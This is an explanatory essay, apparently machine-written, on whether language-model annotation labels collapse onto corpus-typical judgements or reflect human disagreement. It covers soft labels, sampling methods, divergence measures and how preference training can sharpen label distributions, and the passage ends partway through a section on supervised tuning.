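# Whether language-model labels converge on corpus-typical judgements or reflect the spread of human views

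## Subjective classification, human disagreement and the convergence claim

Annotation means assigning a category or a rating to a text. Researchers and companies use it to study large collections of writing and to produce training examples for software. People used to do nearly all of it, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share. Much of the work is subjective classification, where careful people can reasonably disagree about, for example, whether a comment is offensive, which emotion it expresses or which side of a dispute it takes.

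*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli et al., 2023) uses a tweet from the Covid-19 pandemic, "2nd wave about to be a bitch", to illustrate how annotators disagree over swearing, which some people find hurtful in any setting and others hardly notice. If ten people labelled the tweet and six chose "offensive", a dataset could record their answers as a hard label or a soft label. A hard label is a single category, usually the one the majority chose (here, "offensive"). A soft label keeps the share for each category (60% offensive, 40% not offensive). A unanimous vote for "offensive" would produce the same hard label, so someone training a classifier on that label alone could not tell that four of the ten people had disagreed.

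Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that reflect real differences of reading or view rather than lapses of attention. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. How common such differences are depends heavily on the task. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found that annotators choosing among 28 categories of emotion were unanimous on only 13.6% of comments in a collection of 58,011 from Reddit. Unanimity is easier with two categories. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, list four datasets of offensive, abusive or sexist language in which all annotators agreed on between 42% and 86% of the texts. The lowest figure comes from a collection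 whose makers deliberately included contested tweets.

### From noise to signal

For a long time the field treated these splits as a defect, because engineers score a classifier by comparing its output with human labels, and the comparison is simplest when each text has one right answer. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes how chance-adjusted agreement between annotators therefore became the measure of a dataset's quality. Researchers blamed low agreement on badly defined tasks or badly trained annotators, and usually responded by writing longer guidelines.

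Aroyo and Welty object that longer guidelines can increase agreement without improving quality. One set of guidelines from 2002 required annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky came somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with one another, even though on one clear reading of the sentence she has left.

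Some statistical methods for combining annotators' labels also assume a single truth. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method assumes that each text has one hidden true label and that each annotator has a characteristic pattern of mistakes. It looks for the labels and error rates that make the recorded votes most probable. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) treats this method as the foundation of many later ones. Applied to the tweet, the method has to treat either the six or the four as wrong, because it cannot represent a text on which both have a point.

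One reason to keep annotators' individual votes is that they carry information about the text. Aroyo and Welty asked annotators what relation a sentence expressed between antibiotics and typhus. The sentence reported that DDT was used in the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus, when antibiotics were in short supply. A careful reader could infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would otherwise be irrelevant, while a more literal reader would see no stated relation. Annotators disagreed about this sentence but agreed about a plainer one that called antibiotics the first-line treatment.

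Later work found that classifiers can use the information in annotator disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that offensive-language labels with low agreement still help in training and do not look random. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers trained on majority labels with classifiers trained on vote shares, using two text datasets and one image dataset. Training on vote shares never significantly reduced accuracy, and it made the classifiers' uncertainty match human uncertainty more closely.

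In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named the position data perspectivism and distinguished a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivism collects many labels for each text and then reduces them to one, while strong perspectivism keeps them all through training and evaluation. Some later writers base the distinction on beliefs about truth instead of procedure. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists, and strong perspectivism assumes that several valid answers coexist. The two distinctions do not always match, since a researcher may believe in a correct answer and still keep every label as a record of how hard it was to find. Low agreement does not by itself prove that a question is a matter of opinion. Basile and colleagues cite the grading of ovarian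 cancer slides, where agreement was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

There is also a moral argument. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) holds that datasets should preserve variation as an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. One can accept that votes carry useful information without accepting this claim.

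### Three sources of disagreement

Whether a split is worth keeping depends on its cause. Some of the ten annotators may have been careless, skimming for swear words or clicking the wrong button. The tweet or the instructions may also be ambiguous. If the instructions ask for "offensive" tweets without saying whether swearing counts when it targets nobody, annotators have to guess. Or all ten may understand the tweet and the instructions in the same way but differ in outlook, for instance over whether casual use of the word demeans women.

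These sources of disagreement call for different fixes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which divides the sources more finely, recommends retraining or removing annotators for plain errors and rewriting the instructions when errors come from ambiguity. It also reports that some managers wrongly treat all low agreement as error and refuse to pay large numbers of annotators, which does not fix a vague rule.

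Sandri and colleagues provide the best count of the sources of disagreement. A linguist went through 2,574 tweets on which five annotators had not been unanimous about offensiveness and assigned each a main cause. Subjectivity accounted for 1,699 of them, ambiguity for 503, missing context for 360 and sloppiness for 12. The last figure is low partly because the dataset's makers had already screened out poor workers. The other figures are less reliable than they look, because assigning a cause is itself subjective. Around 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and a second linguist who labelled 200 of them reached only moderate agreement with the first. The first linguist also had to infer personal bias from a tweet's topic, without knowing who the annotators were.

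Another approach is to ask the same people again, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends. If a 6 to 4 split reflects outlook, the same six should choose "offensive" again next month, whereas if it reflects carelessness or a toss-up, some people should change their votes. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so any single 6 to 4 vote is a rough estimate. Harvey and colleagues quote a count showing that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive report such a retest.

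In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they judged the differing answers to be correct at the same time, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different interpretations, which the annotators recognised as valid even when they did not share them. Raw labels therefore overstate how much people differ, though some real difference remains after correction.

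### The convergence claim and its rivals

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, or on problems with checkable answers. Xu and colleagues contrast post-training data, which can record judgements that somebody asked people to make, with a pretraining corpus, which developers gathered passively. Nobody asked the corpus's writers to judge the tweet, and their text records which words people have tended to put near which others.

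In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had one model, Llama2-13B, label tweets about Brexit and conversations with chatbots while answering as people of various backgrounds. They concluded that its labels tend to "converge around features inherent in the model's underlying corpus".

Stated exactly, the convergence claim has two parts:

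- On texts that divide people, a model's labels settle on one judgement and do not follow the spread of human answers.
- That judgement is the corpus-typical one, meaning the label that associations in the training text make most likely, whatever the annotators at hand would say.

Researchers can observe the narrowing by comparing a model's soft labels with human votes. That the corpus causes it is a hypothesis, which Sarumi and colleagues inferred without measuring the corpus. Their evidence of narrowing is also uneven. On the Brexit tweets, agreement between the model's individual personas ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its output, compared with 0.35 between the human annotators (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, compared with 0.65 for people, so at the most random setting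 the personas agreed slightly less than the humans had. Some of the Brexit gap may arise because the prompt also asked about hate "towards Brexit", while the original annotators had looked for hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration.

Suppose a model gives the tweet the same label every time. The convergence claim would explain this, but so would three rival accounts.

The model may be giving the annotators' majority label. If so, it is a cheap substitute for an annotator vote, though it leaves out the minority view. Its labels should then match the majority label on each text, including a tweet full of swear words that most annotators consider acceptable.

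The model may instead give one social group's view. Pavlovic and Poesio, comparing twelve early studies, mention one that found a single, left-leaning perspective in models' answers to opinion questions. Such a model should agree with the same group across many texts, even where most annotators disagree with that group. This needs testing task by task, because Xu and Jurgens find that group membership matters to how people label in socially charged tasks, such as judging toxicity, but explains little in some others.

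The remaining rival explanation, and the most favourable to the models, is that a model may read an ambiguous text as a careful person would. The swear word in the tweet describes a wave of infections and insults nobody. If the rule defines offensiveness as an attack on a person, a careful annotator would answer "not offensive" with some confidence, and a model that did the same would be right to ignore the six. The *ToxiREX* annotators withdrew many of their disagreements on a second look, which gives this explanation some support. If it is correct, the label should change when someone rewrites the rule, and the model should stay divided on texts that still divide careful people.

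These accounts can easily predict the same label. If the annotators resemble the people who wrote most of the corpus, the majority label, that group's view and the corpus-typical judgement may all be the same. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, make a parallel point about codebooks, the written definitions and rules that annotators are told to apply. A model may reach a correct label through the codebook's definition or through what it already associates with the category's name. Both normally lead to the same answer, so an accuracy score cannot show which one the model used. Evidence for the convergence claim has to come from cases where the accounts predict different labels.

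### How models became annotators

The early case for model annotators rested on price and accuracy. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included judging a text's topic, its relevance and its stance on a piece of internet law. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, roughly a thirtieth of what the workers cost. Two ChatGPT runs gave the same label 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a lower one. Pairs of crowd workers agreed 56% of the time, and pairs of trained annotators 79%.

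Those results were striking for a 2023 model, but they provide little evidence about how it labels contested texts. Gilardi and colleagues scored accuracy only on texts where both of their trained annotators agreed, so the accuracy scores leave out any tweet on which the two disagreed. The agreement figures for the model and for people also measure different things, because two runs of one model are closer to one person answering twice than to two people answering once. The model's 97% agreement is a merit if disagreement is noise, but if disagreement reflects more than noise, we would expect such a score under the convergence claim.

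Researchers nonetheless adopted model annotation quickly. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice in computational social science and found only 8 that argued against it, while many recommended it without rigorous validation. By 2026, according to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers were increasingly writing codebooks for models to read. The conclusions of early studies tended to depend on how they evaluated the models. Of the twelve studies that Pavlovic and Poesio compared, ten judged models against a single correct label, and nine of those found them promising as annotators. The two that examined the spread of human opinion concluded that the models were not ready.

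If the claim holds, its consequences depend on what the labels are for. Someone who needs only the majority label loses little, provided that the corpus-typical judgement matches the majority's. Someone who wants to know how people respond to a text can be badly misled. If ten annotators labelled each of 1,000 comments and split 6 to 4 on every one, they might return 6,000 judgements of "offensive" and 4,000 of "not offensive". A model that labelled every comment "offensive" would put the share of offensive judgements at 100% instead of 60%, and a moderation filter trained on its labels would have no examples of the minority judgement. Running the model ten times per comment would not recover the 4,000 "not offensive" judgements if its runs nearly always agree.

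## How a model's soft labels are obtained and compared with human votes

Researchers commonly get a soft label from a language model in one of four ways. They can run the model ten times on each comment, read the probabilities it computes for each answer, ask it what share of people would choose each category, or count the answers of several models. These methods measure different things and can give different results for the same comment, so a finding that a model's labels are too narrow is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced the labels.

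### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Researchers ask the model whether a tweet is offensive, tell it to answer "yes" or "no", and read the probabilities of those two words before it writes anything. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, with other tokens sharing the rest, dividing both by their sum, 0.80, gives a soft label of 90% offensive and 10% not offensive.

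The method requires access to token probabilities, which companies do not always give. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, can see every probability. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) had access to at most the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used repeated sampling for GPT-5. Most of the models it tested gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1, unlike the shares of people who answered "yes". *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes the same pattern in earlier work on opinion surveys, where models put most of their probability on a few answers.

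When a model puts most of its probability on one label, that shows which label it will give, but it is weaker evidence of what the model has learned about human opinion. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the chance that a biased coin would land heads, then asked for a simulated flip. The probability of the token "H" should have equalled the stated chance, but it was often far off. The models' answers were much closer when they were asked for 30 flips in a row or for the chances themselves.

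### Repeated sampling

When a model writes, software normally picks each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If an answer has probability pₖ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is:

pₖ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the tweet's 90% becomes about 99%, and at a temperature of 2 it becomes 75%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token. For a one-word answer, sampling many times at temperature 1 only gives a noisier estimate of the token probabilities than reading them directly. Sampling adds information when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because different runs can reason differently and reach different labels.

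Inoshita and colleagues collected ten answers per text at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, collected ten at a temperature of 0.7, or 0.6 for models trained to reason at length. Their prompt asked for the label that people would most likely choose. If most annotators labelled a text "offensive", a model that predicted them perfectly would give that answer all ten times, and its soft label would be 100%. The wording of the prompt would then make the model appear to narrow the spread of human views.

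### Verbalised distributions

Researchers can instead ask the model what percentage of annotators would call the tweet offensive. Its estimate need not match the label it would give. A model could label the tweet "offensive" every time and still estimate that 60% of annotators would do so. The convergence claim would then hold for its labels but not for its estimates. Meister and colleagues call this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and measure it as the extra error when a model produces a series of individual answers instead of stating the shares.

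Asking for shares also saves work, because one answer covers every category. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models how likely a traveller would be to fly to each of 300 American airports. They judged it infeasible to collect repeated single choices at that scale.

Verbalised shares usually come closer to human ones, as *BehaviorBench* (2026) found for general-purpose models. But anyone who needs individual labels has to draw them at random from the stated share. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) also objects that training models to predict the next token limits how well they can report a distribution on request. The coin test shows that a model can repeat a share it has just read, but this only partly answers the objection because estimating a share is harder.

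### Pooled models

The remaining method is to give several models the same instructions and count their votes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". This runs from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* uses a different scale, on which 1 means that every model chose a different label. Ten models that split evenly between two categories would score 0.30 on that scale, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

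A pool of models measures how much those models differ, so the result depends on which models are included. On the airport question, Huang and colleagues found Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Changing the prompt shifted the answers less than changing the model size did.

Adding models also helps less than the head count suggests if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies a formula from survey sampling:

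effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another had an average error correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ask how many randomly chosen human votes would estimate the human shares as well as the models do. If 60% of the population would call the tweet offensive and 40% would not, m random votes have an expected squared error of 0.48/m, summed over both categories. A model that always answers "offensive" has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which equals the expected error of 1.5 random votes. The 32 models they pooled were together equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 votes, depending on the dataset.

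### Random draws and different people

Inoshita and colleagues warn against treating ten runs of a model as ten annotators. They use sampling only to approximate the model's own soft label.

One problem is that temperature acts on every text in the same way. A temperature of about 5.4 would turn the tweet's 90–10 label into 60–40, but it would also turn a 99–1 label into 70–30, even on a comment that every annotator finds offensive. The labels would be more spread out but contain no new information about which comments divide people.

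In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained some small classifiers on majority labels blurred by the same amount on every text, and others on the votes of 100 annotators. The correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement reached 0.64 with real votes, but never rose above 0.49 with blurred labels, however strong the blurring.

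In the emotion data of Inoshita and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought GPT-5.4-mini's labels slightly closer to the human shares (the divergence fell from 0.575 to 0.554), but the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement stayed at about 0.21. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller open-weight model, that correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.21, and nearly all of the rise came by a temperature of 0.3. A little randomness can therefore reveal uncertainty that a temperature of 0 hides.

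Human disagreement also has a structure that independent model runs lack. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses data in which much of the disagreement came from lasting tendencies of individual annotators, some of whom were consistently stricter than others. An annotator who objects to swearing in one tweet will probably object to it in the next, but a model's seventh run on one tweet has no such connection to its seventh run on another. Even if the sampled shares matched the human shares on every item, the runs would not reproduce these consistent differences between annotators.

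*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) finds that one person who labelled the same text again was less consistent than models were across repeated runs. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the person's passes were months apart and the models' runs were almost simultaneous. Repeated runs can still help flag ambiguous texts, though Nakamura and colleagues found that how well this works varies by model.

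### Measures of spread and distance

Once both sides have a soft label, researchers need a way to compare them. Let pₖ be the share of annotators who chose category k, and qₖ the model's share. Entropy measures how divided one set of shares is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two categories split evenly. The tweet's 6–4 vote has an entropy of 0.97, while a model that always answers "offensive" has an entropy of 0.

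Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between two distributions by comparing each with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

For the tweet, the human shares are (0.6, 0.4), the model's are (1, 0) and the midpoint is (0.8, 0.2). The human sum is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.151, and the model's is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322. The average of the two sums is the divergence, 0.236. If the model were scored against the majority label instead, its answer on this tweet would count as fully correct.

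A divergence does not show whether the model's estimate was too high or too low. A model that put the offensive share at 8% would also score about 0.24 on this tweet, even though it would get the majority wrong. Readers comparing papers also need to check which version of the measure each one reports. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020), the source of a widely used dataset with 100 labels per item, reports the square root under the same abbreviation, which would turn 0.24 into 0.49.

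The midpoint is there for a practical reason. Cross-entropy, an older measure, multiplies each human share by the logarithm of the model's share, so a model that gives no chance to a label that four people chose gets an infinitely bad score. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, dropped cross-entropy in favour of simpler distances. For two categories, the simplest is the mean absolute distance between shares over N texts:

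(1/N) Σ |p − q|

Here p and q are the human and model shares for "offensive" on each text. The tweet contributes |0.6 − 1| = 0.4. Some researchers add the gaps for both categories, which doubles the figure. For ratings on a scale, the competition used a distance to which confusing 1 with 5 adds more than confusing 1 with 2.

Correlation of variances asks whether the model is most divided on the texts that most divide people. With two categories, the variance of the human votes on a text is p(1 − p) and the model's is q(1 − q). Researchers calculate both for every text and correlate them:

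Corr(p(1 − p), q(1 − q))

Variance measures how much annotators disagree, but not which label most of them chose. Suppose two of ten annotators call a comment offensive, and a model's estimate of that share is 80%. Both variances are 0.16, so the estimate matches the amount of disagreement but swaps the majority and the minority. The error does show up in the absolute distance between the two shares, which is 0.6.

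A model can also be closer to the human votes on average and still misjudge which texts are more divisive. Ni and colleagues give an example with two texts whose true shares are 0.33 and 0.40. A model that predicts 0.40 and 0.33 misses by 0.07 on average but gets the order wrong. A model that predicts 0.15 and 0.40 misses by more, 0.09, but gets the order right. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model can also score well on contested texts by predicting about 0.5 for everything. That model would miss by only 0.1 on the 6–4 tweet, but by 0.5 on any text where everyone agrees.

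Calibration, a common check on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, does not measure how closely soft labels match the split in human votes. Ni and colleagues note that if human votes on a text split 60–40, a model that picks the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because the check counts the majority label as the truth. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) studies the use of soft labels in a later regression, and none of these measures show whether soft labels improve that regression.

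### The noise floor from few annotators

All these measures treat the human shares as known, but most datasets have only three to five annotators per text. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call the tweet offensive, and a model predicts exactly 0.6. If a researcher recruits five of them at random, the observed share can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1:

| "Offensive" votes out of five | Chance | Perfect predictor's miss |
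|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.4 |

Weighting each miss by its probability gives an average of 0.166. On such texts, no model can do better than this on average without knowing which five people the researcher will recruit. A model that scored 0.2 would therefore be close to the best achievable average, while one that always answers "offensive" would miss by 0.4 on average. This minimum falls to 0.12 with ten annotators and 0.04 with a hundred, and it is also lower for texts on which people mostly agree.

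The majority label is noisy too. In the same example, three or more of the five would choose "not offensive" 32% of the time, and a model that correctly predicted the population's majority would then be marked wrong.

Having few annotators makes measures of disagreement even less reliable. In the inference data, Kohli's study of annotator numbers found that the entropy of three annotators' votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation was 0.74 with ten annotators and 0.85 with twenty. A model that reproduced the 100-person entropies exactly would therefore reach a correlation of only 0.44 on a dataset with three annotators per text.

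Ni and colleagues test models on a subset of texts where at least two annotators disagreed with the majority. This sensibly guards against a single careless vote, but some texts in such a subset are still not very divisive. For example, a comment that 90% of people would call offensive has about an 8% chance of splitting five annotators 3–2.

Sampling a model's answers can also add noise to its soft labels. Meister and colleagues calculated that, in their survey data, even an estimate from 30 draws would differ from the true distribution by 0.115 on average, and many studies use only ten draws.

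### What each account predicts

Low entropy in a model's labels for divided texts can be consistent with the convergence claim and all three of its rivals, so a large divergence cannot decide between them. The signed difference between model and human shares is more informative because it shows the direction of the errors. Inoshita and colleagues calculate it for each category by subtracting the average human share from the model's average share.

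In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments that all contain swear words, human votes split 6–4 towards "offensive" on half the comments and 6–4 towards "not offensive" on the other half. A model that always gives the majority label differs from the share of "offensive" votes by 0.4 on every comment, but its errors cancel out to an average signed error of 0. A model that labels every comment "offensive" because of the swear words has an average signed error of +0.5.

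Agreement between models and their response to new definitions can also help distinguish the accounts. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed more on texts where the three human coders disagreed. In the tasks where the coders were more reliable, the models' average disagreement score was 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they split. This favours the careful-reading account, but a score of 0.250 is roughly what an 11–2 vote among 13 models would produce, so the models still mostly agreed on the texts that split the coders.

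When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook, chance-adjusted agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models then agreed with the coders almost as well as the coders agreed with each other. We would also expect this result from careful reading. However, the coders were the three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, and they may interpret a codebook more similarly than a wider group would.

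| Account | Entropy of the model's labels | Direction of error | Agreement between models | Response to new definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus-typical judgement (the convergence claim) | Low, even where people split | Towards the label that similar wording usually attracts, even against the majority | High where training text overlaps, including on shared mistakes | Weak; the old label tends to persist |
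| Majority label | Low, even where people split | Towards the larger side on each text | High, because all models match the same majority | The label changes when the annotators' majority changes |
| One group's view | Low where that group agrees, higher where it is divided | Towards that group's answer, even against the majority | High among models that favour the same group, lower otherwise | The label changes when that group would change its answer |
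| Careful reading | Low where the rule settles the answer, high where careful readers still differ | Towards the answer the rule supports, and away from careless votes | High on clear texts, lower on ambiguous ones | Strong; the label follows the new rule |

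## Why training might favour one typical judgement

Pretraining does not in itself push a language model towards a single answer. Training adjusts the model's next-token probabilities to favour the tokens that writers actually used. If writers continue a passage with word k a share pₖ of the time, and the model gives that word a probability of qₖ, the average training loss is:

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

The expected pretraining loss is smallest when the probability the model gives each word, qₖ, equals the share of writers who use it, pₖ. When writers split 60–40, the best prediction is therefore also 60–40, and a model that always predicted "offensive" would have a higher loss. If labels converge on one judgement, the cause must lie in who the writers were, how well the model learned from them, or something that happens after pretraining.

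### Writers are not a sample of readers

A corpus contains only the words of people who chose to write, and some people write far more than others. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, and 80% of group A but only 40% of group B would call the Covid tweet offensive, which gives 60% overall. If group A wrote four times as much of the relevant text as group B, a model that fitted the corpus perfectly would put the share at 72%. If group B wrote four times as much, the model would put it at 48%, and its most likely label would be "not offensive" even though most people would call the tweet offensive.

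The same problem arises within each group. Someone upset by the tweet has a reason to post about it, while someone who hardly notices the swearing will rarely write that it is fine.

The corpus may also contain no judgement of the tweet, in which case the model has to generalise from similar passages. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the passages that judge a use of the word "bitch" condemn it, because most of those uses were insults aimed at somebody. A model that relied mainly on the word would give "offensive" a probability of 90%, even for a tweet about a wave of infections. A corpus-typical judgement could arise this way. But next-token training also works against this, because a model that can tell insults from complaints about a virus will predict text better. We can't determine from theory alone how much weight a given model puts on the word.

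### From a 60–40 estimate to a uniform label

Labels can converge even if pretraining teaches a model the exact distribution of human judgements. If 60% of annotators would call a tweet offensive and 40% would not, the model at temperature 0 labels it "offensive" on every run, and does the same for every other tweet with that split. Scoring by accuracy encourages this. If each label is checked against the judgement of one randomly chosen annotator, a model that always answers "offensive" for these tweets is right 60% of the time. A model that answers "offensive" on a random 60% of runs is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

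Token probabilities are often far more lopsided than the 60–40 split they would show if this were the whole explanation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, and switched to B when they swapped the percentages. Across their tasks, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens ranged from 3.75 to over 16, while a 70–30 split corresponds to a gap of 0.85. At a gap of 14, the second option has a probability of less than one in a million. Restoring the 70–30 split would then take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

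This tests whether a model can carry out a stated split, as did the coin flips that Meister and colleagues requested, not what it has learned about opinion. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025), which studies subjective labelling, cites earlier findings of similarly "spiky" probabilities in models trained on human preferences.

### How preference training changes the odds

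In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the score were all that mattered, the model would do best by giving the top-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

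Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage. For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model and π(y) its probability after tuning. With a penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives:

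π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this formula as the basis of DPO, a common training method that does without a separate reward model.

For two labels, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer "offensive". Under the standard model of preference comparisons, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model is at 50–50 and β is 1, the tuned model ends up at 60–40, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it ends up at 98–2. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe this as one way a slight majority in the preference data can become a strong preference in the model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings, including a weak penalty, define a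 target that is already concentrated, so training that works as specified can cause a model to collapse.

The reference model can also distort the result. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a reference model that favours one answer by 99 to 1. Suppose that answer is "offensive", but 60% of raters prefer "not offensive". With the penalty weight β at 1, the tuned model still gives "offensive" a probability of 98.5%. With β at 0.05, the probability falls to 3%. So a strong penalty preserves the model's earlier judgement, while a weak one replaces it with the raters' majority view. Both produce nearly uniform labels, but only the first result matches the convergence claim.

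Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add a reason why raters might themselves favour what is typical of the corpus. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the reward into the answer's true usefulness and a bonus for typicality, which they measure by the reference model's own probability:

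r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Putting this into the earlier formula gives:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If two labels are equally useful, the last factor cancels and tuning raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α is twice β, the power is 3. A 60–40 split becomes 0.216 to 0.064, or about 77–23, which is the same split as sampling the reference model at a temperature of one third would give.

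The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to call the more typical answer in a pair more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model (a model fresh from pretraining) to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. Each standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.4 to 1.5. In four other preference datasets, the more typical answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although the preferences in one of them came from GPT-4 rather than people.

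This is good evidence that raters reward typical text, but it does not measure how much that sharpens a label. Typical answers may also be clearer, in which case raters are partly rewarding usefulness. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, so with β at 0.1 the power would be 1.06 instead of 6.7. The effect would not shrink this way for a one-word label, but the raters were judging chatbot answers, so α for labels is unknown.

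Typicality bias also cannot change which label the model favours. It widens the existing lead, turning a 45–55 split into about 35–65, so if the reference model favours the human majority's label, the tuned model will too. With two labels, it keeps the texts in the same order from most to least divided. If a model favours the wrong label, or is most uncertain about the wrong texts, something else must be responsible.

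### Supervised tuning can narrow labels too

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. If the examples for a prompt split 60–40 between two answers, the model should in theory learn to give them in that ratio. A dataset with only one answer per prompt should push the model towards giving that answer every time.

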